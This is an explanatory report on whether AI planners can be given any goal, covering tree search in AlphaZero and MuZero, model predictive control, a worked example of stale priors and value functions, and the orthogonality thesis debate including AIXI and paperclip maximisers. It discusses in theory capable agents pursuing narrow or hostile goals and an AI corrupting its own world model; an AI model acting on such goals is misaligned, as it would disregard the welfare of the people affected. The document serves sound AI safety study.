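# Can an AI planner be given any goal? The separation of objective from search

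## How a planning system is built and where its goal enters

A planning system, or planner, is a computer program that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. It has three parts. The world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. The objective gives each outcome a score. The search procedure tries out sequences of actions in the world model and keeps those whose outcomes score best. Planners play chess and Go at a superhuman level, schedule deliveries and steer simulated robots.

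In principle, the objective is a separate part of a planning system. If it is replaced with another, the same knowledge and search skill should serve a different goal. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how far this holds for real systems. The best-known claim in the dispute is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. If engineers can build such agents, a very capable machine could pursue a narrow goal and give no weight to anything else.

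However, planners that work well contain more than three parts. Their builders add learned shortcuts to keep the search from taking too much computation, and training fits those shortcuts to one particular goal.

### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chess board or the angles of a robot's joints. An action is something the system can do in that state. After each action the system receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The function that produces this number is the most common form of objective. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is equivalent to a reward with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

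The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A planner therefore gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

The value function V(s) estimates the return that a system can expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Both estimates hold for one objective and one way of behaving. For example, a good estimate of White's chances of winning is little help to a player who wants White to lose. The policy prior is a learned guess, available before the search begins, at which actions are good in a state. It guides which actions the search tries first.

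The mathematics gives a reason to expect that a planner's objective can be separated cleanly from its model of the dynamics. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the next state depends on the current state, the action and the environment, while the reward depends on the task. A glass falls off a table in the same way whether the task is to break it or to save it. A planner can therefore reuse the same dynamics for different reward functions without adapting anything, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes as a main attraction of planning.

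### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It uses the rules of each game, which it is given, as a perfect world model (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its successor, MuZero, learns its world model instead (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Both choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search.

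The current position is the root of a tree, each possible action is a branch, and each resulting position is another node. The full tree is far too large to build, so the program builds a small part of it through many short passes, called simulations.

Every simulation starts at the root and has to select a branch. For each action a in state s the program keeps N(s,a), the number of earlier simulations that took the action; Q(s,a), the average result of those simulations; and P(a|s), the probability that the prior gives it. The program takes the action with the highest score under this rule:

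Q(s,a) + c · P(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in s, and c is a constant. The Q term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions with a high prior probability and shrinks as an action collects visits. The √N(s) factor slowly raises the bonus for an action while the search visits others. MuZero sets c to 1.25 plus a term that grows too slowly to matter much in searches of ordinary length.

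The program chooses this way at each node down the tree until it reaches an untried action, where it adds one new node. The world model computes the next state and any reward on the way, and the actions from that state start with no visits and a Q of 0. A neural network then returns a value for the new state, which stands in for everything that would happen afterwards, and a set of prior probabilities for later visits. Finally, in the backup, the program adds the rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node and uses the total to update the average Q of each action it passed through.

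Schrittwieser and colleagues ran this cycle 800 times per decision in board games and 50 times in Atari video games. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited action at the root, or draws one at random with probabilities based on the visit counts. It then searches again from the new position.

According to Murphy, the learned prior controls how broad the search tree gets, and the learned value function controls how deep it has to go. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which uses the program to try out altered rules of chess, likens the prior to a "first glance" at the board. This guidance lets AlphaZero search far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues report that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a champion conventional program, and lost none of their hundred games. Much of AlphaZero's skill is therefore in its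 network, which was trained to win at chess.

Choosing actions by visit count gives the prior further influence on the outcome. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the counts approximate the policy that maximises expected Q minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The weight of the penalty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the policy starts near the prior and follows the Q values more closely as the search lengthens. An action with a low prior may need a large budget before the search samples it even once. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same optimum as the policy at which all actions have equal selection scores.

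### Model predictive control

Tree search suits games, where the options at each step are few and distinct. For a robot arm, whose motors accept a continuous range of commands, engineers more often use model predictive control. The planner proposes action sequences of a fixed length, simulates each one in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, and picks the sequence with the highest total. It executes only the start of that sequence, usually a single action, then observes the resulting state and plans again from there.

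A planner can propose action sequences at random, a method called random shooting. The cross-entropy method is more efficient. It draws sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best few, refits the curve to them and repeats.

A plan of this sort fixes later actions before the planner knows which states it will reach, and this can lead it to choose the wrong first move. In an example Murphy borrows, going down earns 20 whatever the planner does next. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states. In each state, one move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but the winning move differs between the two. A planner that must commit to both moves in advance therefore values going up at 15 and goes down. A planner that could observe the state before its second move would go up and earn 30 every time. Replanning after each step limits the loss but cannot repair a first move based on a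 wrong estimate.

In the method described so far, only the objective contains a goal. In practical versions, the goal also enters other parts. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the architectures of AlphaZero and model predictive control very similar, and the resemblance is clear in TD-MPC2, a system that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 control tasks. It has five learned components: an encoder that compresses observations, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function that covers what happens after the last planned step, and a policy prior that supplies some of the candidate sequences. Because the planning horizon is short, the planner would ignore everything past it without the value function.

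### Five places where a goal leaves its mark

A goal can enter a planner through the reward, the value function, the policy prior, the things the model represents, and the data the model learned from. Only the reward is meant to hold a goal. This report calls it the goal slot, the place where the objective sits and where someone could replace it without changing the rest of the planner.

Some planners do not keep the goal in a separate component. In AlphaZero, the objective is a rule outside the network that scores a finished game as +1, 0 or −1. In MuZero, however, a single learned function takes a state and an action and returns both the next state and the reward. To change that reward, a developer must add a new predictor or bypass the old one, and either way must be able to determine the new reward from the model's internal states.

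The value function can contribute far more to a plan's score than the rewards the planner adds up itself. If a planner looks three steps ahead, with γ = 0.99 and a steady reward of 1 per step, those three rewards total 2.97 and the value function supplies the remaining 97.03. If the reward function is then replaced but the value function is not, 97 per cent of each plan's score still comes from the old goal. The proportion falls as the horizon lengthens, but longer horizons require more computation and let errors in the model build up.

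A planner's policy prior can encode much of its goal. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari games to a single simulation, so that the program picked moves from the prior alone, and it still played well. By the end of training, the network had absorbed most of the benefit of search. This is useful while the goal stays the same, but if the goal changes, the network will still favor moves that suited the old one.

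The representation is harder to inspect. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and policies, so the internal state need not keep enough information to reconstruct what the system observed. If an object's colour never affected the score, the model may drop it, and an objective that rewards red objects then can't be evaluated from the internal state. This approach has sound reasons behind it. Murphy explains that a model of limited size that tries to predict every pixel may use its capacity on the background and miss the small moving object that matters. Some designs go further and deliberately give the model the goal. When TD-MPC2 learns many tasks at once, all five of its components, including the encoder and dynamics model, receive a learned code for the task.

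Training data reflect the goal that a person, or an earlier version of the system, was pursuing when collecting them. A chess program that plays to win, for example, sees few positions in which a player has tried to give away the queen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in dozens of MuZero agents trained on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout. The learned model predicted a policy's returns less accurately the further that policy was from the one that had gathered the data. The paper also found that the policy prior reduces the problem in normal use, because it steers the search toward actions where the model is accurate. An engineer who changes the goal and removes the old prior, so that it won't bias the search, therefore also frees the search to explore actions where the model is less accurate.

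### Separation at design time and at run time

The claim that goals and planning skill are separate can mean two things. Design-time separation means that for any goal, someone could build or train a capable system that pursues it. Run-time separation means that a finished system can switch to a new goal without retraining. Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the two and argues that full flexibility is too inefficient to be the normal case.

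Design-time separation is a much weaker claim than run-time separation. An engineer who wants a program that loses at chess as fast as possible can start from an untrained network, score defeats as +1, and let it play against itself for as long as it takes. If the program becomes very good at losing, that supports design-time separation for the goals of winning and losing. It doesn't show what would happen if the engineer took the finished AlphaZero, reversed the scores and changed nothing else. The five places where the goal enters matter mainly for this run-time swap, because it changes only the reward, whereas training from scratch changes all five.

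Run-time separation also comes in degrees. A system's search may compute scores for a new objective, but the system may still act on the new goal badly, or only after far more search than the old goal needed.

### A worked example with two moves

Suppose the root of a search tree offers two moves, left and right. Training under an old goal set the prior to 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right. Under the new goal, left is worth 0.1 and right is worth 0.9. Assume that c is 1.25, that untried moves have a Q of 0 as in MuZero, and that every simulation through a move returns that move's worth. Before the first simulation, both selection scores are zero, and the search breaks the tie by choosing left.

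On simulation 2 the score of left is 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.95 × 1/2, or about 0.69. The score of right is 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06. The search keeps choosing left because the score of right is only a small bonus that grows with the square root of the number of visits. After 27 visits to left, the score of left has fallen to 0.320 and that of right has risen to 0.325, so the search first tries right on simulation 28. With equal priors it tries right on simulation 2.

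Once the search has reached the 0.9, it takes right repeatedly. But the program chooses its move by visit counts, which take longer to change. At 50 simulations, the budget that MuZero used for Atari, left still leads by 27 visits to 23, so a program that plays the most visited move picks the worse one. Right takes the lead after five more simulations. At 800, the budget for board games, right leads by 759 to 41 and the old prior no longer matters. A more extreme prior takes longer to overcome. If training had given right a prior of only 0.01, the search would not have visited it until simulation 218.

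Part of the delay comes from counting visits when the values are already known. Grill and colleagues propose computing the action probabilities directly from the Q values and the prior. At 50 simulations in this example, their formula gives the action "right" a probability of about 80 per cent, while the visit counts give it 46 per cent. They also propose drawing actions at random from these probabilities during the search. An untried move with a low prior can then get its first visit by chance, before its bonus overtakes the other move's score.

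All this assumes that the search gets accurate scores for the new goal. Suppose the old value function also stays in place and returns 0.8 for left and 0.1 for right. The table shows the results for each combination, with the same c and opening move.

| Prior for right | Value function | First visit to right | Visits after 50 simulations (left–right) | Visits after 800 (left–right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
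| 0.05 | new goal | simulation 28 | 27–23 | 41–759 |
| 0.5 | new goal | simulation 2 | 4–46 | 21–779 |
| 0.05 | old goal | simulation 201 | 50–0 | 798–2 |
| 0.5 | old goal | simulation 4 | 45–5 | 776–24 |

A stale prior costs time, and more search makes up for it. A stale value function is a different kind of fault. With the old values in place, resetting the prior brings the first visit to right forward from simulation 201 to simulation 4, and it barely changes the decision, since the search looks at right, receives 0.1 and goes back to left. Running more simulations of the same depth only confirms the error. (MuZero also rescales Q to the range of values it has met in the tree, which would shift these figures somewhat.)

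Searching deeper can correct this error. The backup adds the rewards along the path, which come from the new objective, to the value at its end. AlphaZero also takes the score of a finished game from the rules, not from its network. Once simulations through right reach the states that give the new reward, the average for right begins to rise. The average for left falls in the same way when simulations go deep enough to show that its old value was too high. Until then, the search keeps preferring left. The correction can be slow because Q is an average over all visits. After twenty values of 0.1, it takes 140 values of 0.9 to raise the average to 0.8. If the reward is forty moves away, in a part of the tree where the old values are very low, the search may never reach it.

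Real agents show the same weakness. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained simple agents in a grid world with two exits, worth 4 and 2. They then lowered the better exit from 4 to 1 and let the agents experience the change only from close by. The other exit was now the better target from nearly everywhere else. This test is gentler than swapping the objective by hand, since the agents could learn the new reward from experience, but it requires the same change in the value function.

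The agents had learned the original task about equally well. One kept recomputing the values of randomly chosen states across the grid, and it switched exits. Another recomputed only the value of the state it was in, so the change affected only the values of states near the changed exit. A third used a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would behave as before. It failed too, because its predictions still depended on behaviour learned for the old goal. Both of the agents that failed wandered back and forth and mostly earned no reward. An agent with no world model did better than either, because it kept walking to the old exit and collecting the reward of 1 there.

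Larger systems also adapt poorly to a change of this kind. Wan and colleagues found this in PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images, and earlier work had found it in MuZero. They believe that MuZero adapts poorly partly because the training targets for its value function cover only states the program has visited.

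## The case that any goal can be paired with any level of planning skill

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can be chosen separately when it is designed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it its usual wording: intelligence and final goals are axes "along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On that definition, a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay can be extremely intelligent, provided it is good at finding ways to count them.

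Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Human minds form a small cluster among all the minds that could exist, and evolution gave them similar drives. An artificial mind need not care about food, status or survival for their own sake, and a search for effective plans can serve any goal.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A larger caveat, given in a footnote, is that although almost every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, engineers who know how to build a superintelligent machine may still find it hard in practice to give it a chosen goal.

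### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the thesis because he considers the literal version false. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it became efficient in the first place. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time the agent checks it. His argument for the remaining goals has three steps.

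In principle, an engineer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and a powerful enough reward maximiser will then pursue it. The obvious examples need impossible amounts of computation, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. Suppose such a maximiser has goal G and tries to design an AI small enough to exist in our world. If it succeeds, a capable real-world agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this must hold that every designer would fail, even a highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to try, which Armstrong finds extraordinary. The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a particular goal is out of reach, though it isn't itself a proof.

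The second step concerns human-level AI that people could build. Armstrong thinks it reasonable that an AI could have any goal that a human has ever had, and human goals range from sainthood to serial murder. Instrumental goals extend the range further, since a person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. A programmer could build both the threatener and the threatened into one system, with a simple routine that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes the rest of the program when progress stops.

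Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third step, to superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a machine might reach only certain goals. Under what he calls "convergence", every superintelligence that humans design ends up with one of a few goals. Under "incompleteness", the weaker possibility, large categories of goals are unreachable. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers with a goal G would try to stop their machine from drifting away from it, and they would have to fail every time, even when forewarned. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

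His most relevant argument for planners concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone can build one, they can connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each option would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. In effect, the Oracle is a world model, and the weaker AI supplies the objective and much of the search.

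That works if the Oracle is equally accurate whatever the question. An Oracle that learned mainly from plans for one goal could be less accurate about plans for another, as He and colleagues found with MuZero's model. The human-level AI can also compare only the options it thinks of, unless the Oracle proposes plans too. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines people could build. For those machines, he concludes that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals.

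### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, divides the thesis into two claims. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, such as making paperclips, an agent that pursues it could exist. The strong form is that such an agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and is as tractable as its goal.

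Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan yields and look for plans that yield many. They would also eat and do useful research along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those people would be.

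Some goals fail this test for everyone. SHA512 is a function that turns any input into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows how to control the output. Suppose an agent wants the SHA512 hash of a digitised quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. Bribing people to pursue this goal wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which actions bring it closer. An agent with this goal would do badly too, but because the goal itself is hard, the example doesn't contradict the strong form.

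A defender could abuse this exception by calling every awkward goal intractable. To prevent that, Arbital limits the exception to the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal in the outside world. If an agent found it harder to remain a paperclip maximiser while rewriting its own code than to remain a benevolent one, that would count against the thesis. Yudkowsky expects no such difference because an agent judges changes to itself by its present goal. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he could foresee the murders. As a commenter on the entry objected, this shows that an agent has a reason to keep its goal, but not how powerful it can become while keeping it.

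Yudkowsky gave the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true. In the same comments Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called that far too confident. They disagreed partly because they were using different standards. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any rival with equal resources, whereas Christiano had in mind efficiency that approaches 100 per cent as systems grow. Christiano thought the only robust argument was that agents with unlimited computation could probably have any goal, and that this didn't settle the question of efficiency.

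### Where the goal stands in AIXI

The standard example of an agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a formula for choosing actions in an unknown environment, over a lifetime of m steps. At each step k the agent takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

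aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max and Σ ranges over the symbols in round brackets after it. The last sum is the world model. Each q is a computer program that represents one hypothesis about the environment. The sum includes every program that outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question when a universal computer U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. This excludes programs that contradict the agent's experience. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler hypotheses count for more.

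The alternating max and Σ represent the search. At each future step, the agent takes the best action and averages over what it might then perceive, as in a game tree that extends to the end of the agent's lifetime. The objective is the sum of future rewards in square brackets.

Suppose an agent has one step left and two programs fit everything it has observed so far. The first is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8; the second is 5 bits long and has weight 1/32. In the first program, going left turns a lamp green and going right turns it red. The second reverses the colors. If green is worth 1 and red 0, left scores 1/8 and right scores 1/32, so the agent goes left. If red is worth 1 and green 0, the same programs with the same weights give left 1/32 and right 1/8, so the agent goes right.

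In Hutter's original version, the rewards come from outside the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out uncertain about the dynamics of its environment and the reward function, and learns about both. To write the goal down directly, a designer can replace the bracketed rewards with a utility function u(a₁o₁ … aₘoₘ), which scores a whole history of actions and observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes AIXI in this form, with the prior and the utility function as separate inputs. The sums then run over observations alone, and the weights and the order of the search don't change.

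This design separates the goal cleanly from the planning, but it has limits. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to infinite histories and proved that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the score. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t earns 1 − 1/t. The agent always earns more by pressing one step later, but it earns nothing if it never presses, so no policy is best.

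Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output after a while. Under a reward sum, the interrupted history is worth whatever reward the agent has collected so far. If an arbitrary utility function replaces that sum, the designer has to decide what the history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating the interruption as the agent's death with treating it as ignorance about what follows, and the choice can change the agent's values.

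### What an uncomputable agent can prove

AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that planning skill, by its nature, forces an agent towards one goal. Its utility function can be chosen freely, and nothing in its search favours being kind over making paperclips. Arbital adds that nobody has given a reason why only the kind version should have practical approximations.

However, no computer can run the formula, because AIXI is only limit-computable. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but it could never signal that it had settled. Scaled-down versions can run, and Hutter reports that a single approximate agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. That supports design-time separation for a few small tasks, but doesn't establish how efficiency varies across goals in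 general.

Even the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent is weaker than it looked when Armstrong relied on it. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, which determines which programs are short. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. The prior gives a large weight to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's other beliefs, so experience never counts against it.

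Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the construction uses a threshold of 0.1. The agent then gives the punishment hypothesis a probability of about 0.91, so it values any departure from the policy at 0.09 at most. It keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the policy, even if a reward of 1 is available elsewhere. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that such an agent may never converge to optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so proving that AIXI has this property doesn't distinguish it from a policy of doing nothing.

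AIXI's behaviour depends on both its prior and its objective, and a bad enough prior can override the objective. The orthogonality thesis can still hold, because it requires only that some capable agent exist for each goal, and a more sensible prior may produce one.

AIXI's goals also concern histories, not the world itself. Arbital concedes that it would not be easy to make this kind of agent care about creating diamonds, because its objective depends only on sensory data. An objective that counts diamonds on camera would score a good photograph of diamonds as highly as real ones. Armstrong's argument has the same gap, since it covers measurable goals but sets aside how to measure them.

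### The self-reference objection

AIXI is separate from its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them contains AIXI.

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, argues that Armstrong's small exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence is enormous. In the essay's argument, a powerful AI that optimises the world needs an accurate world model, which must include the AI itself. Because its goal concerns the world, it also concerns the AI. The essay concludes that any such AI must value the integrity of its world model, or else corrupting the model will be easier for its search than changing the world.

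Commenters replied that the agent needs no extra value to keep its model accurate, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. To make paperclips, for example, it has to know where the wire is. The objection also confuses taking the agent into account when planning with having a goal about the agent. A paperclip maximiser must take itself into account as a cause of paperclips, but its goal is still only about paperclips. Armstrong's exception covers goals that are about the agent's own ability, such as "become less intelligent".

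The objection does expose a gap in what AIXI proves, since some goals may become unstable once an agent can model and rewrite itself. Arbital acknowledges that the simplest formulas leave this open, and cites work on agents that reason about their own successors and also take any utility function as input. As of early 2017, the most recent of these agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. So the evidence against the objection still comes from agents that nobody could run at scale.

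### The obliqueness objection

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that all goals converge as intelligence rises. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She disputes the assumption that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay fixed.

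One of Taylor's arguments is that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sun equally likely. Now make rain twice as likely as sun, and halve the value of everything that happens in the rain. The expected value of every action falls by a third, so their ranking is the same and the agent behaves as before. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which beliefs and values the agent has. Taylor infers that if beliefs are not independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone trying to infer a finished system's goal, but less of a problem for an engineer who writes the objective as a separate piece of code and knows which part is which.

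A second argument uses logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market of betting programs. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, systems using this procedure don't all converge on the same probabilities, but each system's probabilities shift as it computes for longer and makes its beliefs more consistent. If a system stored its values in the same way, those values would shift too.

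Keeping the values in fixed code avoids that but raises what seems to be Taylor's strongest objection. An objective has to use some set of concepts, and a more intelligent agent may replace them. For example, "paperclip" is a natural category for a person in an office but an awkward one for a physicist describing fields and particles. Someone has to translate the old goal into the new concepts, and Taylor finds the known methods unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky can reply that the difficulty comes from the goal itself, since the people taking the aliens' bribe would also have to work out what counts as a paperclip. That reply preserves the strong form of the thesis, but it implies that many ordinary goals are less tractable than they seemed.

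Taylor doesn't think any of this makes advanced AI safe. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are almost completely linked, "3 degrees off", though she says it is unclear what that number measures. Wei Dai, another researcher, replied that aligning superintelligences matters as much as before, as long as they can end up with different values and only some of those values are acceptable to people.

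### The moral realist objection

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks. If this view is correct, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI which is a genuine moral agent would then align with objective values whether or not its designers want that. It also says that moral agents can break moral laws but not physical ones. But if they can break moral laws, an AI could know what is right and still not do it.

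Bostrom answers that the thesis is about skill at planning, which an agent may have without moral understanding. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit calls this irrational. Even so, the man could be an excellent planner, and would schedule his most painful operations for Tuesdays. In the same way, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Or it could grasp those facts and still act against them because its other desires are stronger.

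Critics can respond by defining intelligence more broadly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, so that machines could dissent from the goals people assign them. This deserves consideration as a proposal for what to build, but it is a weak objection because a machine that fails the broader definition may be just as good at planning.

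The historical evidence on whether more intelligent people are more moral is mixed. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends the possibility of an immoral superintelligence, but takes seriously the idea that intelligence and moral competence go together. It cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists brilliant people with very different morals, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who did support the Nazis. Both are weak evidence about machines, since all these people had human brains and grew up in human societies.

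*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection without relying on moral facts. It argues that evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to meet an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence has values built in. This is a fair description of animals, and it suggests that a process that produces intelligence may also produce particular goals. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some other process can produce intelligence without doing so.

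### Possible is not the same as likely

Many of these objections fail because they show only that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others, which the weak thesis allows. But because it allows this, the weak thesis is much less informative than it sounds. One commenter on the Arbital entry complained that people defend a true but useless version, then draw conclusions from a useful but implausible one, perhaps without noticing the switch.

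"Freely vary" and "orthogonal" suggest a statistical claim, that you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" can mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all combinations are about equally likely. His arguments support the first reading.

The argument from the size of the space of possible minds has the same weakness. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital admits that a sceptic could use the same argument to claim that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. The number of possible minds with a property is a poor guide to how often engineers will build a mind that has it.

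*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more carefully, to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. This means we can't rely on intelligence alone for safety, but it doesn't follow that a capable AI will probably have a bizarre or hostile goal. Bostrom does think a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Its truth depends on which goals developers aim for and which ones their training methods produce.

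## The case that a fully replaceable goal is possible but expensive

The orthogonality thesis is about which machines could exist, not how much computation they would need. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that a planner with a fully replaceable reward function needs an enormous amount of computation because it has to work out every plan from scratch at every step. Developers therefore train systems to store the results of planning in a policy or a value function, which takes little computation to use but serves only one goal.

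Some systems go further and drop the separate world model. The original deep Q-learning programs learned Atari games directly from the score, so their training only rewarded representing what affected the score. If a later goal depends on information the system didn't represent, the system can't recover it.

According to Millidge, a fully flexible system has to give up all these savings. It must keep information that only some other goal would need, avoid shortcuts that suit the present problem, and never store solutions to recurring tasks. He therefore places real systems along a trade-off curve, with full flexibility at one end and efficient specialisation at the other. He thinks the slope of the curve matters because it could determine whether the future holds a few fully general systems or a very large number of narrow ones.

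Several commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is about design-time separation, which this argument doesn't address. Millidge accepted the point and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for his subject. The remaining claim, about run-time separation, is that a system that can immediately take any new goal will need more resources or perform worse than one built for a single goal. The practical question is whether that flexibility takes more resources than retraining would.

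Another commenter noted that foundation models, the large models trained on broad collections of data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes many goals but far from all of them. The essay doesn't quantify the curve, but theorists have calculated two of the resources required, data and computation.

### The price in data

Suppose a robot must explore an unfamiliar place before anyone has chosen its goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much more exploring it needs than a robot that knows its goal. They assume a world with S states and A actions, few enough to list in a table. Each episode lasts H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

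In the exploration phase, the agent moves around and records what happens, but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. Someone gives it a reward function, perhaps chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and it must compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best, so the recorded data must be good enough for every reward function.

For each state, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for reaching it and learns policies that get there. It then follows policies picked at random from this set and counts how often each action leads to each next state. An ordinary planner can use the resulting table with any reward. The algorithm can neglect states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, that state hardly affects the expected return.

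The number of episodes this takes grows as S²A/ε² times a power of H. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². A learner that knows its single reward in advance needs only about SAH²/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes, or roughly a thousand times as many in a world with a thousand states.

The factor depends on how much the agent has to know about each action. For one goal, it needs a single number, the average value of the states the action leads to. To handle every possible goal, it needs the probability of each of the S possible next states, because a later reward function could make any of them important. Exploring separately for N goals takes an amount of data roughly proportional to N times S, so exploring once for all goals takes less data when there are more than about S goals.

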